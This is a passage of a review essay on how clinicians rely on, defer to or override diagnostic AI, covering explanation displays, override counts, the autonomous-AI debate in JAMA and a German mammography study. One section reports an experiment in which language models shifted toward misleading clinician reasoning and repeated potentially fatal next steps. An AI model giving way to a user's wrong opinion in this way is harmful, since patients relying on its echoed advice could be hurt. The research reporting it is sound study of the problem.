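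Radiologists shown a ranked list of diagnoses agreed with its first choice 63% to 80% of the time when that choice was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong.

It is also hard to say how much of this agreement was overreliance, because the study counts a radiologist as following GPT-4 if they gave the same diagnosis, even if they would have reached it alone. The list was wrong in seven cases and the step-by-step version in four, and some of the list's additional errors may have been in cases where radiologists tend to make the same mistake. With so few wrong answers, one or two that radiologists found tempting could change the percentages considerably.

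### Heat maps as a warning

Earlier experiments tested whether clinicians notice when an explanation shows a bad reason for an AI's output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI outputs came from deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over.

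Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps, and the difference of about 2 points could be due to chance. The biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. This should have been a clear warning, but most clinicians who followed those models apparently did not see it as one.

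*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser et al., 2024) compared written explanations with heat maps in an experiment with 85 healthcare practitioners reading chest X-rays. Written explanations led to overreliance, and showing a heat map beside the text reduced it. A heat map can visibly contradict the text. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the map highlights the right shoulder, the reader can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the text, the map or the diagnosis.

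### The same explanation, different readers

An explanation can make some people's decisions worse even if the average doesn't show it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a small study at Oxford. Nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one junior obstetrician estimated fetal age from 65 images of fetal heads. They did this first without AI, then with the model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between rounds. The explanation matched parts of each image to parts of training images for which the fetal age was known.

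The average error was 23.5 days without AI and 15.7 days with the model's estimate. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6).

To measure reliance, Nicolson and colleagues calculated how far each clinician moved towards the model:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer first estimates 140 days, the model gives 160, and she settles on 153. She has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's estimate, so the weight she gives it is 0.65. The average weight in the study was also 0.65 with the model's estimate alone. With explanations added it was 0.71, which was again no clear change.

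She was right to move towards the model's estimate if it was closer than hers to the fetus's true age. If the fetus was 158 days old, the model was off by 2 days and she was off by 18, so her reliance was appropriate. If it was 145 days old, she was off by 5 days and the model by 15, so moving towards the model's estimate was overreliance. By this definition, reliance was appropriate for 66% of the images without explanations and 69% with them. With explanations, clinicians ignored a better estimate from the model about twice as often as they followed a worse one.

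The clinicians' confidence in their own answers rose slightly with explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. But they saw the explanations last, and may have been more confident only because they were doing the task for the third time. Their stated trust in the model did not rise and may have fallen.

Individual results varied far more than the average suggests. With explanations, six clinicians became more accurate, three of them by about 6 or 7 days, and four became less accurate, two of them by more than 4 days. One of those two said the explanations had made her lose interest in the model's opinion, so she stopped revealing its estimates. Another clinician, whose error barely changed, said that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation needed. This is close to London's view that hospitals should judge a model by careful testing.

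The more helpful clinicians found the explanations, the more their error tended to fall (a correlation of 0.74). By contrast, Nagendran and colleagues had earlier found no correlation between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how much it influenced their prescribing. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues asked about beforehand, including experience and attitudes to AI, predicted which clinicians would find the explanations helpful and improve, so a hospital could not have chosen in advance which staff should see them.

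*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a larger study, found similarly mixed results. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's prediction alone and with the prediction plus explanations. Their average accuracy, giving equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with explanations, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

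That doesn't mean explanations harmed 20 dermatologists. A doctor who reads two sets of cases under identical conditions will usually do a little better on one of them by luck. To show that an explanation harms a particular doctor, researchers would have to test her repeatedly and find that she keeps doing worse with it.

Confidence can also rise without a matching gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda and colleagues reported that explanations made dermatologists more confident in their diagnoses and more trusting of the system. According to Xu and colleagues, that study found no significant difference in accuracy. A supplier that relied on a survey of the dermatologists would therefore have overstated the benefit of the explanations.

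### Showing the model's confidence

These experiments provide less evidence about displayed confidence than about explanations. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, even the basic display included the AI's confidence, so no group saw a prediction without it. The results show what an explanation adds to a prediction with a confidence figure, but not the effect of the figure itself.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) isolated the effect of displayed confidence in an experiment outside medicine, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked people online to predict whether other people earned more than $50,000 a year. Seeing the model's confidence helped participants follow the model when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people also need knowledge that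 makes up for the model's mistakes. Without it, people can see from a low confidence figure that the model may be wrong, but they still have to guess the right answer.

A clinician often has such knowledge, so the figure could be more useful to her. Xu told Columbia DBMI that a good health AI should sometimes warn users not to rely heavily on its answer. Ratings that barely vary, like those of Dolphin and Knowles's skin models, could not support such a warning.

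A model's overall accuracy figure has the same weakness as a constant confidence rating. Suppose a model is right about 98% of clear X-rays and 58% of blurred ones, and four in five X-rays are clear. Its overall accuracy is 90%. A doctor who knows only this average will trust the model too little on a clear X-ray and far too much on a blurred one. If the screen instead showed the model's accuracy on past X-rays like the one in front of her, she would see 58% for a blurred one and know to give her own judgement more weight.

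### Who answers first

A radiologist's agreement with a model is worth less as an independent check if she sees the model's output before forming an opinion. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order also affects accuracy. People who saw the AI's output from the start did much better on their first answer, as expected with an accurate AI. By the second answer, accuracy was similar in the two orders, with a difference of half a point for lay people and 2 points for physicians, both well within chance.

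Even so, according to the preprint's abstract, seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong. This is based on the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, that share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. A low success rate distorts this measure for physicians, but it should affect both orders about equally, so the increase may well be real.

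The two orders also differed in whether people could see the AI's output when they made their final decision. Those who answered first could see it, while those who saw the AI first decided after the output had disappeared from the screen. Xu and colleagues did this so that everybody would answer twice, but it means the final answers were given under different conditions.

Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that seems to show the opposite. In that research, diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when they arrived before the doctor had formed a first idea, but did little when they arrived afterwards. Both findings make sense if early advice influences doctors more than late advice. Early advice would then raise accuracy when it is good and lower it when it is bad, so the order that gives the best average accuracy would depend on how good the tested model's advice is.

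The better argument for having the clinician answer first is that it records her own opinion. When her answer differs from the model's, the hospital can compare both with the eventual diagnosis.

### Why the results conflict

Written explanations gave radiologists the largest gain in Spitzer and colleagues' study but gave primary care physicians the smallest in Xu and colleagues'. The two studies tested different kinds of explanation. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, GPT-4 reasoned step by step to its own diagnosis, so asking for the explanation also changed the diagnosis. In Xu and colleagues' study, GPT-4V justified a diagnosis that another model had already made, and the diagnosis was the same with every display. Xu and colleagues' design is therefore the better test of the effect of the explanation alone.

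Expertise probably explains some of the rest, because a reader needs to know a subject fairly well to find the fault in an explanation. The radiologists were working in their own field, and those without AI were right 78% of the time on the cases where all three formats agreed. The primary care physicians were naming skin conditions from a photograph, and without help they were nearly always wrong.

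Earlier work partly fits this. Nicolson and colleagues cite a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped non-specialists read X-rays but gave specialists no significant benefit. Clinicians can still be misled despite their expertise. Nicolson and colleagues also cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong predictions made clinicians' decisions worse, and in Jabbour and colleagues' study, biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9 points even though evidence of the bias was on the screen.

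The display matters too, though less predictably. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of four displays for physicians was almost the reverse of the ranking for lay people. The order of answering had little effect on final accuracy.

These questions are harder to settle because participants saw few wrong outputs. Each lay person in Xu and colleagues' experiment saw two, and Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step group saw about four. A study of whether explanations help doctors override the AI would need many more. It would also need to use the same diagnoses in every group and record each doctor's opinion before she saw the AI's.

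### What a photograph leaves out

These experiments barely test broken-leg exceptions, cases in which the clinician knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. Xu and colleagues' participants did not know the patient's age or history, and Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists had the same short history as GPT-4. The results therefore do not show how well doctors use such facts, or whether an explanation helps them notice that the model lacked one.

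Besides naming a disease, a real doctor can feel a lump, take a sample or ask the patient to come back in a week. Xu and colleagues asked the physicians whether they would refer the patient or order a biopsy, but the preprint's main results count correct diagnoses. A physician who mistakes a skin lymphoma for eczema and refers the patient to a dermatologist counts as wrong, although the patient may get the right care. Spitzer and colleagues likewise did not measure how much harm the wrong diagnoses would have done.

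The mix of cases was also artificial. Half of the photographs that lay people saw were melanomas, a far higher share than among the moles people worry about at home. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, the clinicians judged the age of a fetus by eye, whereas sonographers normally measure its head and look the result up on a growth chart. Nobody trains to judge it by eye, so the clinicians may have been more willing to accept the model's estimate.

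Most participants also used the system only briefly, and opinions can change with use. In the study by Nicolson and colleagues, clinicians' average comfort with using such a model in their own practice fell from 4.3 out of 5 before the study to 3.5 after it. A doctor who used one for a year would learn of some of its mistakes when patients came back, and she might get better at recognising them. She might also stop looking closely because the model was right so often. A session with 12 photographs is too short for either to happen.

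## Experiments with clinicians: who is right when expert and AI disagree?

A clinician who sees a model's output before deciding can accept a right output (correct acceptance) or a wrong one (harmful acceptance), or reject a wrong output (correct override) or a right one (harmful override). To decide whether experts should prevail, a hospital needs to know how often to expect each result, but few experiments publish all four counts. In most experiments, the answers don't affect real patients, and "harmful" means only that the final answer was wrong.

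### A full count from one experiment

In Barrett's esophagus, the lining of the lower gullet changes and occasionally becomes cancerous. Doctors look for early cancer with a camera, and even specialists miss it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) had 22 endoscopists judge 96 videos with and without an AI system that laid a heat map over suspicious tissue. Pathologists had already established the correct diagnoses from tissue samples.

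The published results cover 1,034 decisions, and adding them up gives the four outcomes.

| Outcome | 18 non-experts | 4 experts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance (AI right, final answer right) | 521 | 194 | 715 |
| Harmful override (AI right, final answer wrong) | 119 | 46 | 165 |
| Correct override (AI wrong, final answer right) | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| Harmful acceptance (AI wrong, final answer wrong) | 71 | 28 | 99 |

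The endoscopists went against the AI 220 times and were right in 55 (25%) of those cases. They were right in 69% of all cases without the AI and 74% with it, while the AI alone was right in 85%.

Roser and colleagues suggest that blind trust in the AI would have produced about 16% more correct assessments. That figure accounts for avoiding the 165 harmful overrides but not for losing the 55 correct ones. The net gain would be 110 cases, or about 11 percentage points.

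They also report that the endoscopists disregarded correct advice in nearly 16% of cases, but this understates their resistance because most of the AI's correct answers only confirmed what the endoscopist already thought. In 240 cases, the endoscopist was initially wrong and the AI was right, but the endoscopist changed their answer in only 86 (36%). In another 70 cases, the endoscopist was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the endoscopist gave up the right answer in 20 (29%). This difference could be due to chance, so there is little sign that the endoscopists could tell good advice from bad.

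The four experts did no better at this. They switched to the AI's answer in 16 of 57 cases when it was right and 5 of 18 when it was wrong, or 28% in both. Non-experts took good advice more often (38%) and bad advice about as often (29%). With the AI, the experts' accuracy rose from 71% to 74% and the non-experts' from 68% to 75%.

Roser and colleagues attribute the experts' reluctance to algorithm aversion. They found that experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one after correct advice, but this rests on five changes by experts and six by non-experts. It is also a strange example of aversion, because in those cases the AI had agreed with the endoscopists' first answers. They may simply have changed their minds on a second viewing.

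A steady heat map was a useful clue to whether a changed answer was right. The map had stayed on screen for more than three seconds without a break in 82% of the changes from wrong to right, but in only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. The endoscopists' own confidence was a poorer guide. On a scale from 0 to 9, it rose from 3.44 to 4.23 when they corrected a mistake and from 2.80 to 3.77 when they made one, though the second rise is based on only 31 decisions and could be chance.

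In interviews afterwards, endoscopists often couldn't say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right". Unlike Meehl's broken leg, which was a fact the model didn't have, this was only a feeling about the same video the AI had analysed. The table shows how accurate such feelings were.

The counts give every error equal weight. Suppose all 55 correct overrides caught cancers that the AI missed, and all 165 harmful ones led only to needless biopsies. The endoscopists' overrides would then have done more good than harm if a missed cancer is more than three times as bad as a needless biopsy. Roser and colleagues don't break the overrides down this way, so we can't tell whether they did more good than harm. Also, about half of the videos showed precancerous or cancerous tissue, a far higher share than an endoscopist would ordinarily see.

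### Ignoring good advice

A larger experiment on brain scans reached a similar result. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They read every scan three times: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans. Participants lost more accuracy by ignoring it when it was right than by following it when it was wrong.

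That comparison depends heavily on the AI's 80% accuracy. Each reader saw 40 right outputs and 10 wrong ones, and so had four times as many chances to ignore good advice as to follow bad advice. Suppose a reader rejected 10% of the right outputs and accepted 30% of the wrong ones. She would make four errors by ignoring the AI and three by following it, even though she was three times as likely to accept a wrong output as to reject a right one. At a hospital with a less accurate model, overreliance could cause more errors than ignoring good advice.

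*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) appears to be an earlier report of the same trial. It adds that clinicians tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. That is nearly the opposite of a justified override, because a doctor who is merely unsure has reason to give the model more weight.

Marks on the scan helped when the AI was right. With them, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. A reader who is right on 80% of scans unaided would then be right on about 88%. The comparison leaves out scans on which the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show whether the marks also made wrong advice more persuasive.

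Many doctors say in surveys that a physician who disagrees with an AI should rely on their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review, found 18 studies in which most respondents (64% to 86%) agreed with this. In Roser and colleagues' experiment, endoscopists would have been right in 69% of cases if they had always kept their first answer. That is worse than they did by sometimes deferring to the AI, and much worse than the AI did. Asking a senior colleague might have helped more, but the experiment didn't test that.

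### Trusting a label after seeing it fail

A doctor who has used a system for months might learn to tell when it is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested whether 223 physicians would learn from outcomes that contradicted an AI.

Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

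The 105 physicians in that experiment gave the drug to 89% of the "high" patients and 56% of the "low" ones. At those average rates, a physician would have seen about 19 of 27 treated "high" patients and about 12 of 17 treated "low" patients recover, roughly 70% in each group. She would also have left about ten more patients untreated in the "low" group than in the "high" group, resulting in about five fewer recoveries.

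The physicians afterwards rated how well the drug worked on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" ones. The right answer was 50 for both, the difference between 70% and 20%. Their rating for "low" patients was almost exactly right, but the "high" label led them to overestimate the drug's effect.

In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of the "high" patients and 37% of the "low" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the right answer was zero. By following the label, they also missed some of the evidence that the drug didn't work. The average physician left only six or seven "high" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison, but left about 19 "low" patients untreated. About 13 of those 19 recovered, which should have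 made the physician doubt the drug.

This harmful acceptance persisted despite feedback, but the experiments don't show that doctors are especially gullible about AI, because neither had a group that saw no labels or a group that saw labels from a human expert. Labels in general may have this effect, since Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in lay people, in experiments that did not present the labels as AI-generated.

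The physicians also had no medical knowledge to weigh against the label, since the disease didn't exist and they knew nothing else about the patients. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a system could be sensible under those conditions, because doctors learn to follow tested classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But nobody told the physicians whether this system had been tested. The argument also justifies their treatment decisions better than their ratings, which were only about how well the drug had worked.

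### The net effect of adding a human

Adding up all four outcomes shows whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

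| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

So people usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Using the same experimental design, Cabrera and colleagues found one task where the combination did worse and another where it did better. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached 90%.

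Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The Barrett's results fit this, since the endoscopists were less accurate than the AI and could hardly tell its good advice from its bad. But this explanation is a hypothesis. The average also comes from experiments published before July 2023, so few of them could have used a modern chatbot.

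Participants may also have had too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. People working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone when they saw the AI's explanations but never the right answers (g = −0.31). They tended to do better when they saw both (g = 0.30), though that estimate comes from only 24 results and its range of uncertainty includes zero. None of the experiments gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

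The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments got feedback after every patient, but it didn't help them. One likely reason is that many patients recover anyway, so a recovery is weak evidence that a label was right. Confirmation that a scan showed a bleed is much more informative. Berger and colleagues also warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Doctors' feedback is often noisy or delayed, and sometimes they get none.

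A chatbot gives a doctor more chances to make mistakes, because she has to decide what to ask it. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and an hour to work on them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the half who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. This difference could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

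We can't tell from the scores how often the physicians overrode the model. Some may have read a good answer and rejected it, and others may never have asked the question that would have produced one. A second trial by the same group in 2025 tested decisions about treatment and further care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than physicians without it and about as high as GPT-4 alone, so adding a doctor to a strong model doesn't always make the result worse.

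In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether radiologists reading chest X-rays saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. The history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's predictions did not consistently improve them, partly because radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinion. Radiologists also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these errors, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone.

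This is good evidence that doctors can use facts a model lacks, but weaker evidence that they know when such a fact justifies overriding the model, because a radiologist can benefit from a patient's history and still misjudge the AI.

Newer systems have widened the gap between AI and unaided doctors, at least on recorded cases. NDTV reports that a system called Mira diagnosed more than 500 emergency cases from their electronic records with 87.1% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians who reviewed the same cases. The comparison didn't include physicians using Mira, so it can't show whether they would have made its answers better or worse.

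### Arguing with the model

A doctor who doubts a chatbot's answer can challenge it and see whether the answer changes, but a change may reflect her opinion rather than an error in the first answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a clinician's opinion affects what a model recommends.

The study used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 versions of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's reasoning attached and an instruction to do its own analysis. The clinician's list of diagnoses included the right one in one condition and omitted it in another.

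The models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average when given the expert's list, and every version improved. Some of this gain is copying, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge, because the right diagnosis was on the list. The misleading list lowered the rate by 5.4 points on average, with a clear drop for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o, an older model, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely dropped. GPT-5 was misled less when it had more time to reason, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not show this pattern.

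The models also repeated dangerous advice. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the bad next steps that clinicians had rated potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11% at its highest reasoning setting. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average rate across all models from 32% to 5%.

A model's agreement is weaker evidence when the doctor has already told it her opinion. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model working alone diagnoses pneumonia in 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. That diagnosis multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4, which raises a 50% probability to 80%. If the doctor first tells the model she suspects pneumonia, suppose it changes its diagnosis to pneumonia in half of the cases where it would have given a different one. It then diagnoses pneumonia in 90% of patients who have it and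 60% of those who don't, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and raises a 50% probability to 60%.

Lopez and colleagues also had simulated clinicians argue with the models over several turns. Some models changed their answers easily and others hardly ever did, but misleading arguments could sway even models that were otherwise resilient. A doctor learns little when a model that nearly always gives way agrees with her, or when one that never gives way disagrees. To interpret either response, she would need to know how often that model changes its answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

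The clinicians' reasoning in these tests was prepared text, so the results are better evidence about the models than about real conversations. But real exchanges between clinicians and GPT-4o showed a similar shift. The share of cases in which model and clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8% to 79% after the model was given the clinician's list.

A doctor can avoid much of the problem by getting the model's answer before she gives her own opinion. If she has already given her opinion, she can say that she is unsure. In three of the models, stating that the clinician was uncertain recovered the accuracy lost to misleading reasoning and kept the benefit of good reasoning. She can also start a new conversation and supply only the fact she thinks the model missed, such as a blood result, without interpreting it.

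### Should the doctor be in the loop at all?

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion piece by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, his research assistant Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla, who both have investments or jobs in AI health care. They argue that AI alone is likely to outperform physicians, with or without AI, at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They think doctors who check the AI's work will probably make it worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some of these tasks alone by 2030.

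In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel argued that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce errors than to find them.

The arithmetic supports him up to a point. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose a doctor overrides a share r of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones, and each question has only two possible answers. Her overrides then change overall accuracy by

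e × r − (1 − e) × f

In the Barrett's experiment, e was 14.9%, r was 35.7% and f was 18.75%, which gives −10.6 percentage points. If a doctor catches half of a model's errors, she breaks even under these conditions:

| AI's error rate | Right outputs she can afford to override |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6%, or about 1 in 18 |
| 1% | 0.5%, or about 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000 |

As the AI improves, the doctor has to become far more selective about overriding it. A doctor who overrides whenever an answer feels wrong will not manage 1 in 2,000, but one who overrides only when, for example, a nurse points out an electrode on the patient's chest might. Like the Barrett's counts, the formula treats all errors as equally bad.

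Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies partly on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. It says that at least 20 of the meta-analysis's 106 experiments were in medicine. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. Both the meta-analysis and the review support the claim that doctors often fail to improve on a stronger model.

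They support it for one way of working, though. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive but very uncertain. In the German mammography replay, having the AI sort the clear cases and radiologists read the rest outperformed both the AI alone and the average radiologist. A hospital that finds its doctors overriding an AI badly could therefore divide the cases between the doctors and the AI before it considers removing the doctors.

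The comparisons of AI with unaided doctors also have weaknesses. OpenAI's o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 difficult cases, while a group of 20 physicians did so in 15.9%, but the physicians saw only 302 of the cases. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. These restrictions put the physicians at a disadvantage, since doctors normally look up rare diseases, but they are unlikely to explain differences this large on their own.

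More seriously, nearly all the cases were written or simulated. Somebody had already examined the patient, decided what mattered and typed it up. As in the experiments on displays, the doctor had little chance to override the AI on the basis of a fact it lacked. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies of this kind and cautions that they do not establish safety or effectiveness in real patient care. Such cases could also make the AI look better than it would in a real hospital, where it would have to work from messier records.

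One cited trial did follow real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The AI group may have been faster partly because the AI could adjust the dose without waiting for the next appointment. That would still benefit patients, but it wouldn't show that the AI's judgement was better than a doctor's.

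Another trial with real patients gave a less favourable result. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, a reply to the piece, cites a randomised trial of a language model in Kenyan primary care clinics. Clinicians who had the model wrote better records of diagnoses and treatment plans than those without it, but their patients' treatments failed just as often. Ranji argues that doing well on a measurable task doesn't guarantee better health. However, the trial tested clinicians with AI, so a defender of the *JAMA* piece could reply that the clinicians held the AI back. Settling that would require a comparison with AI alone.

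The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, rejects the argument. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Owens (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. In an online post quoted in The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, he wrote that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but that medicine is more than a collection of tasks. The same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that leaves physicians responsible for weighing evidence, competing risks and each patient's wishes.

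Whyte's question about chest pain shows what patients may prefer. That matters, but it doesn't show which treatment would work better. None of the experiments above supports a general rule that a physician should have the last word on a diagnosis, and the Barrett's study counts against one. Whyte's stronger point is that a diagnosis is only part of a decision, as with the 92-year-old who may not want surgery for her lung nodule. But a doctor can respect her wishes without overriding the AI's estimate of cancer. So Whyte and the *JAMA* paper could both be right if the AI made the diagnosis and the doctor and patient decided what to do about it.

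Both sides have something to gain. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which provides primary care with AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. Emanuel is a partner in a firm that invests in health companies, according to The Medical Republic, which also criticizes a press release for describing the opinion piece as a peer-reviewed study. The AMA represents doctors, whose work and income are at stake. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies to the authors' critics that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. He also considers it entirely possible that doctors who override AI make outcomes worse. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, most of which comes from researchers outside the dispute.

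Emanuel concedes that only a few of the studies took place in real clinics, and blames this on unsettled regulation, liability and payment rules. Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, made the same point when he called the argument unproven. To test it, researchers would have to assign similar patients to AI alone, to doctors with AI, and to a system that divides the cases between them, then compare how the patients fared. They would also have to record each override and the reason for it. Without that record, they couldn't tell whether a poor result for doctors with AI meant that the doctors had nothing to add or that many careless overrides had outweighed a few valuable ones.

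## Clinical services in use: recorded overrides, clinicians' reports and legal duties

Hospital software can easily count how often clinicians reject an AI's output, but this override rate measures only how often they agree with it. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no answers about 1,000 patients and gets 900 right. One doctor overrides exactly the 100 wrong answers, and another overrides 100 of the right ones. Both have an override rate of 10%, but the first is right about all 1,000 patients and the second about only 800. To tell the two doctors apart, the hospital has to find out the correct answer for each patient.

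### An override rate without clinicians

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports that a new scoring method cut the override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. The rate was 99.3% when the model's stated confidence was 70% to 79%, and 1.7% when it was 90% to 99%, a level the paper describes as near-complete clinical acceptance.

No clinician accepted or overrode anything in the study. Yu and colleagues took 6,689 old records of patients with heart and circulation problems from a Boston hospital. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5, write a diagnosis for each, and a formula then decided whether to count it as overridden:

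score = w₁ × confidence + w₂ × similarity + w₃ × length

Confidence is the model's own rating, rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1. Similarity measures how close the model's diagnosis is in meaning to the recorded one. Length is 1 for a diagnosis of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 otherwise. The model also rated how clear its reasoning was, and that rating set the weights and the cut-off. A diagnosis that scored below the cut-off counted as an override.

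For the clearest reasoning, the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the cut-off was 0.55. Take a diagnosis with full confidence, a suitable length and a similarity of 0.1, the lowest the formula allows:

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.73

The formula accepts this diagnosis even though it hardly resembles the recorded one. The low override rate at high confidence therefore follows largely from the weights. The overall rate fell because Yu and colleagues kept adjusting the formula and its cut-offs, and a cut-off of zero would have lowered the rate to 0%.

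Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted or overridden diagnoses were right. They also print the 1.7% beside a count of 390 out of 2,298, which would be 17%; their other totals imply a count of about 40. The formula could not run unchanged on a new patient, because there would be no recorded diagnosis to compare with. They say they will compare the formula's overrides with those of physicians in future work.

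### Mammograms that the AI flagged and radiologists cleared

PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 breast screening sites in Germany, recorded real overrides (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI support. If a radiologist using the viewer called an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the viewer showed an alert and marked the area. The radiologist could then change her answer or keep it.

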